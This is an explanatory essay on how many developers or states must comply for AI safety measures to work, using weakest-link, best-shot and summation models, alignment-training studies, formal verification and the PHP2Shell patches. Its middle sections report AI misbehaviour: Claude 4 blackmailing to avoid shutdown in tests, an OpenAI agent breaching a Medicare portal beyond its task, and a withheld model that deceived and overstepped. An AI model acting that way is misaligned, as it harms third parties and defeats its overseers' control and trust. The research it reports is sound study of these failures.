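# How many actors must comply for an AI safety measure to work

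## How the number of actors who comply decides whether a safety measure works

Companies, governments and researchers have proposed many measures against the dangers of artificial intelligence, including training methods that make models behave as their developers intend, defences against misuse, controls on the sale of AI chips, outside testing, tighter security, agreements to slow development and limits on publishing models. These measures differ in how many actors must comply. Some protect people when a single company adopts them, while others do very little until every capable company or state has joined. The *required share* of a measure is the share of relevant actors, by number or by capability, that must comply before it gives most of its protection. Its *residual protection* is the protection it still gives when some of those actors do not comply.

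A software patch can work if one AI company acts, but a ban on publishing dangerous models needs every company that can build them to comply. If an AI company uses its model to find a security flaw in a widely used program, it can write a fix and offer it to everyone who runs the program, including its rivals' customers, without any other AI company's agreement. The ban concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify them. If four companies keep the weights of a dangerous model private and a fifth publishes the weights of a similarly capable one, the restraint of the four does little to reduce the danger, because anyone can copy the fifth company's files. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that users can remove the guardrails from such models. The effect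 on everyone else is the same whether the fifth company is a *holdout*, which never accepted the rule, or a *defector*, which accepted it and then broke it.

### Four kinds of shared benefit

Economists call a benefit a public good when its supplier cannot withhold it from anyone and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Clean air is the usual example. Standard theory assumed that the amount of such a good is simply the sum of what everyone puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways: the amount may equal the smallest individual contribution, or the largest. Economists also study goods that appear only once contributions pass a threshold. If xᵢ is the effort of actor i, and X the amount of the good that everyone ends up with, the four kinds look like this:

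| Kind of good | Amount that everyone enjoys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Slowing climate change |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating polio |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Diverting an asteroid |
| Threshold | X = B if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | A common technical standard |

In the last row, B is a fixed benefit and T is the threshold. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city's defences to explain the other three. If one wall protects the city and its strength depends on the builders' combined work, the wall is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, it is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the defence is a best-shot good.

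The economist Scott Barrett applied this kind of scheme to countries in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Jonathan Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) describes the result as a spectrum, running from goods that one country can supply alone, through goods that need some or most countries, to goods that need every country. Limiting climate change falls in the middle. Monaco can stay out of an agreement without doing much harm because it emits so little.

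Barrett has a separate category for mutual restraint, where countries provide the good by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Restraint works like a weakest-link good when one breach is enough to cause the harm, and like a summation good when each breach adds a little. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights is the weakest-link kind.

One difficulty with thresholds is that people may not know where they lie. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an experimental study, suggests that scientists might have to narrow the uncertainty about a climate tipping point to between 10 and 30% of its value before the fear of crossing it would lead groups to act together. For most AI risks, nobody can estimate even roughly how much compliance would be enough.

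### Who has a reason to contribute

Hirshleifer found that free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it, causes less undersupply under the weakest-link rule than in the summation case, and more under the best-shot rule. People can't rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort when the smallest effort decides the outcome, but they can all wait for somebody else to act when the largest effort decides it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction on people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

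Varian's model shows where the difference comes from. Let P(X) be the probability that a shared system keeps working, vᵢ the value that actor i places on its working, and cᵢ the cost to actor i of one unit of effort. Actor i chooses its effort to maximise vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ. Under summation, it wants the total to rise until vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ, the point at which one more unit of effort adds just as much expected value as it costs. The actor with the highest ratio of value to cost wants the largest total, so it does all the work and the others do none. (The same temptation drives economists' stable-coalition model of treaties, in which each member asks whether it would do better outside.)

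Under the weakest-link rule, no actor gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor, so each matches the others up to its own preferred level. The actor with the lowest ratio of value to cost sets the highest level the group can sustain. Every lower level is also stable, including zero. If each actor expects the others to do nothing, none has a reason to start.

Hirshleifer's result is less reassuring for AI than it sounds. A company that thinks the danger is remote has a small vᵢ, and one that finds safeguards expensive has a large cᵢ. Either can set the level of safety for everyone. This is similar to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for everyone. Varian shows that when actors value a system equally but differ in their costs, a larger group makes a summation system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable,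 because it is more likely to include both an actor with very low costs and one with very high costs. So each new *frontier developer* (a company training models at or near the highest level of capability) may help with some safety measures while making others harder to sustain.

### Three classes of measure

The formulas suggest three classes of AI safety measure, though no published classification sorts the main proposals by the share of actors who must comply. A measure works with a minority when one capable actor can supply the benefit to all, as with a best-shot good. It works with a majority when the benefit grows with total compliance, or when the benefit appears at a threshold that most actors can reach together. It needs every actor when the least careful one determines the outcome, or when the threshold is too high to reach without all of them.

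Whether a safety measure needs a minority or a majority of actors to comply depends partly on whom it is meant to protect. A company that trains its model more carefully protects its own customers immediately, whatever its rivals do. The public is also exposed to the rivals' models, so it gets only that company's share of the possible benefit.

An example with invented figures makes the classes easier to compare. Take five developers, each with a 4% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and a safeguard that cuts a developer's chance to 0.4%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is one minus the chance that all five developers avoid one:

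- with no compliers, 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5%
- with four compliers, 1 − 0.996⁴ × 0.96 = 5.5%
- with five compliers, 1 − 0.996⁵ = 2.0%

The result is different if the risk comes instead from five groups of attackers, each of which starts with a different developer's model but will switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. When four developers comply, all five groups use the fifth developer's model. Each group still has a 4% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 18.5%. It falls to 2.0% only when the fifth developer also complies.

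The safeguard could instead be a defence, like the software patch, that one developer can supply to everyone and that weakens attacks made with any of the five models. In that case, the first developer to comply achieves the whole reduction in risk.

| Developers who comply | Independent accidents | Attackers choose the least guarded model | One developer's defence protects all |
|---|---|---|---|
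| 0 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Full compliance removes 16.5 percentage points of risk in every column. When accidents are independent, three compliers achieve 58% of that reduction, so the required share is three developers out of five and the safeguard belongs to the majority class. Four compliers achieve 79%. When attackers can switch to a developer that lacks the safeguard, one holdout eliminates the benefit. In practice, four compliers would usually still achieve a small reduction, because some attackers will not bother to switch and the holdout's model may be less capable than the others.

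### Why the same measure can change class

As the example shows, the share of actors who must adopt a safeguard depends on whether it protects against accidents or attackers. Varian's paper also models a single defender facing an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the defender has to spend everything it can while the attacker keeps attacking. An attacker who can choose among five AI models needs only one whose developer has a higher ratio than the attacker's.

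Accidents can also follow the weakest-link rule. If all five developers train their models so similarly that one unforeseen condition would make every model fail at once, their risks are no longer independent. In the extreme case, the total risk equals the largest individual risk, which is 4% if four or fewer developers comply and 0.4% if all five do. The risk with no compliers is much lower than in the independent case, but partial compliance does not reduce it.

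A similar problem arises among AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and increasingly deal with one another. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) discusses shared defences, including registries that identify each agent and logs of its actions. The least secure component may limit the security of the whole system. If so, compliance by the major actors is not enough, and the usual regulatory strategy of concentrating on the largest firms is misdirected. But where damage stays inside the system that failed, large firms' compliance still removes most of the harm.

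Time matters as well, because abilities spread. A restriction at the leading companies holds only until someone outside the agreement catches up, and recent measurements put that delay at a few months:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary ones had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.
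- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and progress of AI, found an average lag of four months on its general capability index in the early months of 2026.
- On cyber capabilities the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open-weight model with the closed models of half a year before, and the British government's AI institute, whose analysis Semafor reported, put the lag at four to seven months.

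If defenders need three months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a restriction may last long enough even if only the few leading companies comply. If repairs take two years, the developers of open-weight models must comply too, and the restriction becomes closer to a measure that works only if every actor complies.

*Leakage*, the movement of a restricted activity from actors who comply to actors who do not, can push a measure in the same direction. The attackers who switched models are one example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns of another, "regulatory flight", in which AI developers shift their activities to places with lighter rules.

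Environmental policy has faced this problem for longer. Conserving forest in one place can shift damage to another, and *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* cites research in which broad international collaboration generally reduced the displaced harm. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the substances it controlled. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that this stopped industries from moving to countries outside the treaty and still keeping their access to markets.

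Leakage is rarely total, and its size makes a large difference. In the five-developer example, suppose four comply. If all four displaced groups of attackers move to the holdout's model, the risk stays at 18.5%. If two groups move and the other two stay and face the safeguards, the risk is 12.2%, the same as when only two developers comply and nobody moves. If none move, it is 5.5%. A rule that makes the holdout's model harder to reach can therefore recover much of the lost protection, even if it requires nothing of the holdout.

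### Counting by head or by capability

A "majority" of developers can mean most of the companies or the companies with most of the capability, and these can be different groups. One measure of capability is computing power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together account for 54% of the total, so an agreement signed by only the other three would cover most of the five companies but less than half of their computing power.

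If risk grows in proportion to computing power, a refusal by SpaceXAI would leave a tenth of the risk uncovered, and a refusal by OpenAI would leave more than a quarter. But proportionality is assumed for convenience, and the estimates of computing power are rough. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) adds that developers rarely disclose which chips they have available, and that the estimates so far cover only the largest US developers.

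In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use from companies of this kind, so a rule that binds a handful of owners can reach developers who never agreed to it. A *chokepoint* is a stage of supply controlled by so few actors that their compliance binds everyone downstream. Ownership of computing power is close to being a chokepoint, but the remaining 29% is outside the five companies' control.

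For a summation good, what matters is each actor's share of the total, while for a weakest-link good it is the number of actors above the dangerous level, however small each of them is. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share may be small enough to ignore for a while in an agreement to limit the total amount of AI development. It can't be ignored in a limit on publishing dangerous weights, because one sufficiently capable model is enough to defeat the limit. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that tops Barry's cyber ranking, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

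### Earlier attempts to sort AI measures

AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, was an early user of Barrett's categories in this area. It considered a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. Taken in isolation, the technical work of making such a system safe was a single best effort, like defence against asteroids, and some country would probably find it worthwhile to attempt alone. Refraining from seizing the benefits for one country or faction was a matter of mutual restraint, which is much harder to secure. A race between governments that distrust each other could also undermine the technical work by rewarding speed over care.

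The expectation that governments would lead is outdated, since companies now train the leading models. Splitting the problem into parts has held up better, but discovering a safety technique also needs to be separated from using it. Discovery is a best-shot good, because one laboratory can do it for everyone. Each developer has to use the technique for itself, and the benefits either add up across developers, as with a summation good, or depend on the weakest link if attackers can choose among models.

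Ben Harack's undated post on Vision of Earth, *Cooperate or perish*, sorts threats to human survival by the least cooperation needed to avert them. It places asteroids under best-shot and greenhouse gases under summation, and warns that AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology may each produce weakest-link risks, which require every major player to participate actively. The post treats AI as one risk with one required share of actors, whereas the paper Harack later co-authored with Blomquist and colleagues places AI in all three categories.

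Blomquist and colleagues classify the joint development of assessment standards as aggregate effort, their term for summation. They classify basic safety capabilities and monitoring, in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI, as weakest link. Breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification, count as single best shots. They conclude that it wastes time to negotiate an international agreement about something individual organisations can do by themselves, or to press individual firms on something only coordination can achieve. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a related distinction in its safety policy between what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

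The paper adds two complications that neat categories can miss. First, calling safety a shared responsibility of all countries may let the few states and companies with most of the power avoid their own responsibility. Second, some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a developer or state may keep a best-shot solution to itself for competitive reasons, in which case it would not protect everyone.

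Another informal way to divide safety measures is by what they would change in a scenario where one company deploys an unsafe system. They could change the technology available to the company, the decision to deploy (by treaty, pressure from employees, or putting a more careful organisation in the lead), or the wider world so that it withstands the deployment. The last option requires the smallest share of actors to comply, because it asks nothing of the company. A safer technology has to be adopted, which happens easily if it adds little expense or work. Changing the decision is the most vulnerable to holdouts. Even if a more careful organisation takes the lead, the original company still deploys its unsafe system at about the same time, unless the leader uses its head start to prevent the harm.

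Experts who write about AI safety as a whole tend to favour broad participation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that AI risks "are usually best addressed by coalitions rather than individual companies or countries". It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lack sufficient incentives to adopt them. Preventing many of these incidents presumably required better practice at one company. A coalition could give that company an incentive to adopt a safety measure, even if the measure would work without a coalition.

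The nearest recent classification is *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are running. It groups them by function (monitoring, verification and enforcement), rates how ready each one is, and maps them to four settings according to who would hold authority: a national regulator, a group of states, the industry itself, or the cloud and marketplace companies through which customers reach the models. It does not classify them by the number of actors who must comply, though its analysis of adversaries comes close. Fifteen of the twenty already have a technical basis in commercial use, but that readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

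## Alignment training at a single company

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model is capable but has no settled way of behaving. The developer then trains it further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses the developer prefers. Alignment training is the part of this further training that aims to make the model pursue the goals its developer intends, including when it works unsupervised.

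A developer can do alignment training without anyone else's agreement because it controls its own data, rewards and release dates. A safer model is safer for everyone it affects, whatever rivals do. Alignment training is therefore a one-company measure for the company's own models. This classification is an inference from how training works. Blomquist and colleagues considered what the whole world needs, and classified basic safety capabilities as a weakest-link good.

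### How Anthropic trained Claude not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working through a company's email finds messages showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this behavior.

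The researchers traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training examples were ordinary chats, while the test had the model using software tools on its own. They think that in this unfamiliar setting Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

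The obvious remedy, training the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, worked poorly. Results improved a great deal when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. In the most efficient dataset, called "difficult advice", a human user rather than the AI faces the ethical problem, and the model gives advice. The percentages below are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or a piece of one.

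| Training examples given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice to a user | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The team produced the difficult-advice examples in six steps, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the writing:

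1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and conduct it wants from the model, into short sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the draft, following some guidance.
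5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to answer in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

The last step matters most. Leaving it out raised misaligned actions to 19%, while leaving out step 4 raised them only to 2%, which is within the margin of error.

Training on near-copies of the test can also hide a problem without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

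Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues note that the tests cover a limited set of situations. They don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating, and they warn that companies with different base models or training systems may get different results.

A test on another company's model gives some reason to take that warning seriously. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied constitution-style training to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Neither the original model nor any of the trained versions blackmailed anyone, so the test couldn't show an improvement on blackmail. Subtler misalignment rose from 1.0% of answers to between 15.0% and 40.5%, depending on how the researchers framed the rules. This is weak evidence against the method, because the training differed from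 Anthropic's and the paper leaves the subtler measure out of its main results. But it suggests that a rival can't assume it will get the same benefit by copying the idea.

### The Medicare portal breach

Nothing Anthropic does to Claude changes the behaviour of a model another company trained. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

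The Australian government had no part in deciding how OpenAI trained or supervised the agent, and for months it did not know about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government may have contributed to the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

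Better alignment training at OpenAI, tighter limits on what the agent could access, or stronger security at the portal might have prevented the breach. More careful training at Anthropic or Google could not have prevented it.

The case also shows why a company may do too little even about its own models. In Varian's terms, a developer weighs the cost of effort against the value it places on safety. A breach in Canberra embarrasses OpenAI somewhat and perhaps loses it some business, but much of the harm falls on other people. The less of the harm a developer bears, the cheaper a safeguard has to be for the developer to adopt it voluntarily.

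### The alignment tax

Researchers call this cost the *alignment tax*: the money, time or capability that a developer gives up to make a model safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the capability part as a difference between two test scores:

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the same model afterwards. If the score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is three points.

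A company will pay the tax without an agreement or a regulator if it gains more than that from having fewer incidents and more trusting customers. Suppose five developers would give up at most 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of their revenue, respectively, for a safer model. If the method costs 3.5%, two of them adopt it. If it costs 0.5%, all five do. With the independent accident risks of the earlier example, the chance of disaster is 12.2% if two adopt it and 2.0% if all five do.

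*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence doesn't support assuming that safety training must make a model less capable, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. An earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), includes that assumption in its definition of the alignment tax, saying that safety training will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It cites earlier work in which models became worse at translation and reading comprehension.

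For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with about 1% of the training text made up of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. They gave each model thousands of choices between an aligned and a misaligned action. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After the usual further training, the models averaged 45 to 47% on seven capability benchmarks, against 49% for the ordinary model.

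Some losses were larger than the average. The model trained on the documents throughout dropped 11 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and another 11 on school science questions. A cheaper version, trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, avoided most of those losses but dropped six points on a broad test of knowledge. Each training run was too expensive to repeat, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The extra billion tokens added less than 0.2% to the computing cost of the first 550 billion, not counting the work of generating the documents.

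These models are far behind the frontier, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over days of independent work. Still, the result suggests that at least some alignment methods are cheap. The difficult-advice dataset also supports this, since 3 million tokens is a trivial amount of training data for a large company. Most of the expense was in creating the many failed or mediocre datasets that came before it, which a rival who reads the paper doesn't have to repeat.

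Capability scores don't measure another part of the tax, the usefulness a model loses when it refuses reasonable requests. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models cultural questions about 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, and the paper counts the 11.5-point difference as a safety tax. The training recipe predicted this tax and model size did not, which is encouraging for adoption because a company can change its recipe.

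### Racing to the top

Low costs make it easier for other developers to follow a careful company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also give them a reason to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt a company's published safety methods. The company's responsible practices also attract recruits, which forces other companies to match those practices. Customers and the media sometimes add to the pressure.

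His best evidence is about hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, recruits increase the private gain from safety, so a developer will accept a higher tax. But this is the testimony of a chief executive defending his company's strategy, and he names neither the practices nor the companies.

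The public record shows alignment methods spreading between companies. Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles, and OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before answering. Tice and colleagues describe both as common at frontier laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "alignment values training". Companies that face the same problem can also develop similar methods independently.

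Practices outside training have spread too. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The timing fits Amodei's theory, but the White House had also called for similar steps across the industry, so government pressure may partly explain the spread.

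Wider adoption has not yet solved the problem. In follow-up simulations, Anthropic found that models from several developers still misbehaved, for instance by altering records or hiding a change to a program's code. The race also favours practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can tell whether a company lets in outside evaluators, but can hardly judge how well its training data teaches ethical reasoning.

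Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly. And he worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits want.

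The disagreement depends mostly on whether today's alignment methods would be good enough if widely adopted. A few months of acceleration may be worth accepting to spread methods that are good enough, but if the methods that matter don't exist yet, acceleration takes away months in which researchers might have found them. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models is still an unsolved problem. This supports Mowshowitz on this point, although it doesn't establish how much Anthropic has sped anyone up.

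### OpenAI holds back a model

Companies sometimes discover before release that alignment training has failed. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

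OpenAI didn't need any other company's agreement to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and the cancellation kept the model from the public completely. The alignment tax was the whole product rather than a few benchmark points. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks without human help.

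OpenAI could bear the loss more easily than most companies because it still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, Sol and Luna, a week before the cancellation. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model and includes a test for deception. The delay from the planned October launch was between two and seven weeks. A model can also do damage before release, while its developer is testing it or using it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), alignment tests and close monitoring for those stages.

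The decision did not bind OpenAI's rivals. In his November essay, Amodei, who runs one of them, still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he argued for a slower pace. Meanwhile, a customer who wanted a capable system could buy one from another company, and OpenAI's decision did not protect that customer from faults in the other company's model.

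## Defences that do not depend on other developers

A defence at the target can protect people even from models whose developers take no precautions. If a hospital fixes a flaw in its software, attackers can no longer use it, whichever AI model helped them look for it. Likewise, a respirator filters a virus no matter who designed it or what help they had.

Most of these defences have two stages. First, one capable company, laboratory or agency can find the flaw or develop the vaccine for everyone, which makes this stage a best-shot good. Then people have to install the fix or take the vaccine, and protection grows with the number who do. So only a tiny share of AI developers has to act, but a very large share of hospitals, web hosts and households may have to. This split is an inference from how the defences work. Blomquist and colleagues label formal verification "single-best-shot", but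 that fits only the first stage.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers usually look for flaws by testing. In one method, fuzzing, a small test program feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to a library (code that other programs reuse) and records any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. Even a 100-byte file has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible contents, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs an attacker might send, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them.

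Such proofs used to take too much labour for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to write proofs for 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to read them.

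The proofs concern 239 of the small test programs, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. For each one, the property is roughly this:

The program exits normally on the modelled machine for every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often use such errors to take control of a computer. An assertion is a check written into the code that fails when something is wrong. Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions that the chip executes, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

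The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. The proofs cover only the functions that the test programs reach, and there are fewer than two test programs per library. A library that decodes a picture wrongly without crashing still satisfies the property. The test programs are single-threaded, and the proofs model a RISC-V chip running Linux, while most servers use other chips. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic published a proof for one complete program on x86, a much more common type of chip. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this proof is the first of its kind.

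Verification specialists warn against reading too much into a checked proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

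Still, ruling out memory errors would remove a large class of attacks. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years and patched some of them before completing the proofs. Anthropic needed no rival's agreement for any of this work. The patches may be the most useful result in the short run, since a bug in source code usually affects every type of chip.

### PHP's emergency fixes

PHP is a programming language that powers some 70% of websites, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. In the first, a request that reaches PHP's memory limit at exactly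 the wrong moment leaves half-prepared data behind, which PHP later treats as valid. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, and a later request uses it. (A proof about a test program that handles one input and exits could easily miss the second flaw.)

A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024. Nobody had a working attack, and each possible fix risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

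The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The public fix came 71 days later. A single project had produced a fix for everyone, with help from one AI company and a few security firms.

Users had to choose to install the fixes. The maintainers gave them to the biggest web hosts before the public release, and Whittaker thinks this probably prevented many break-ins. But Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 4.4 million internet-facing PHP services the day before the release. About 79% of those with a known version ran a branch that PHP no longer supports. Even if every supported service had updated at once, only about a fifth of the services with a known version would have had an official fixed release.

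That number probably overstates the danger, because it counts an abandoned hobby site the same as a bank and because companies that distribute Linux often repair old PHP versions themselves. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) explains that PHP's maintainers also published minimal source-code fixes for three older branches. Deniz's firm secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours, helped by an up-to-date inventory and automated upgrades. Owners of old routers and office appliances, many of which also contain PHP, rarely have such an inventory or automated upgrades.

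*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first known attempt on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Few attempts seem to have succeeded. In the second week, the security commentator Sanabria knew of no breaches and believed that none of the public attack programs worked. But one server left unpatched as a challenge, with $2,000 of Bitcoin as the prize, held out for only about 19 hours before a researcher got in.

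Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the emergency was real or "mass hysteria". The absence of a disaster can't settle this, because successful patching would also have prevented one. Whittaker attributes the outcome partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

A filter run by one large company might have protected websites whose owners did nothing. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many sites, was confident enough in its filter to hold a public contest to break it, but Deniz reports that someone succeeded. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a PHP developer's warning that upgrading was the only mitigation. Upgrading once was not enough, because *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete PHP2Shell repair.

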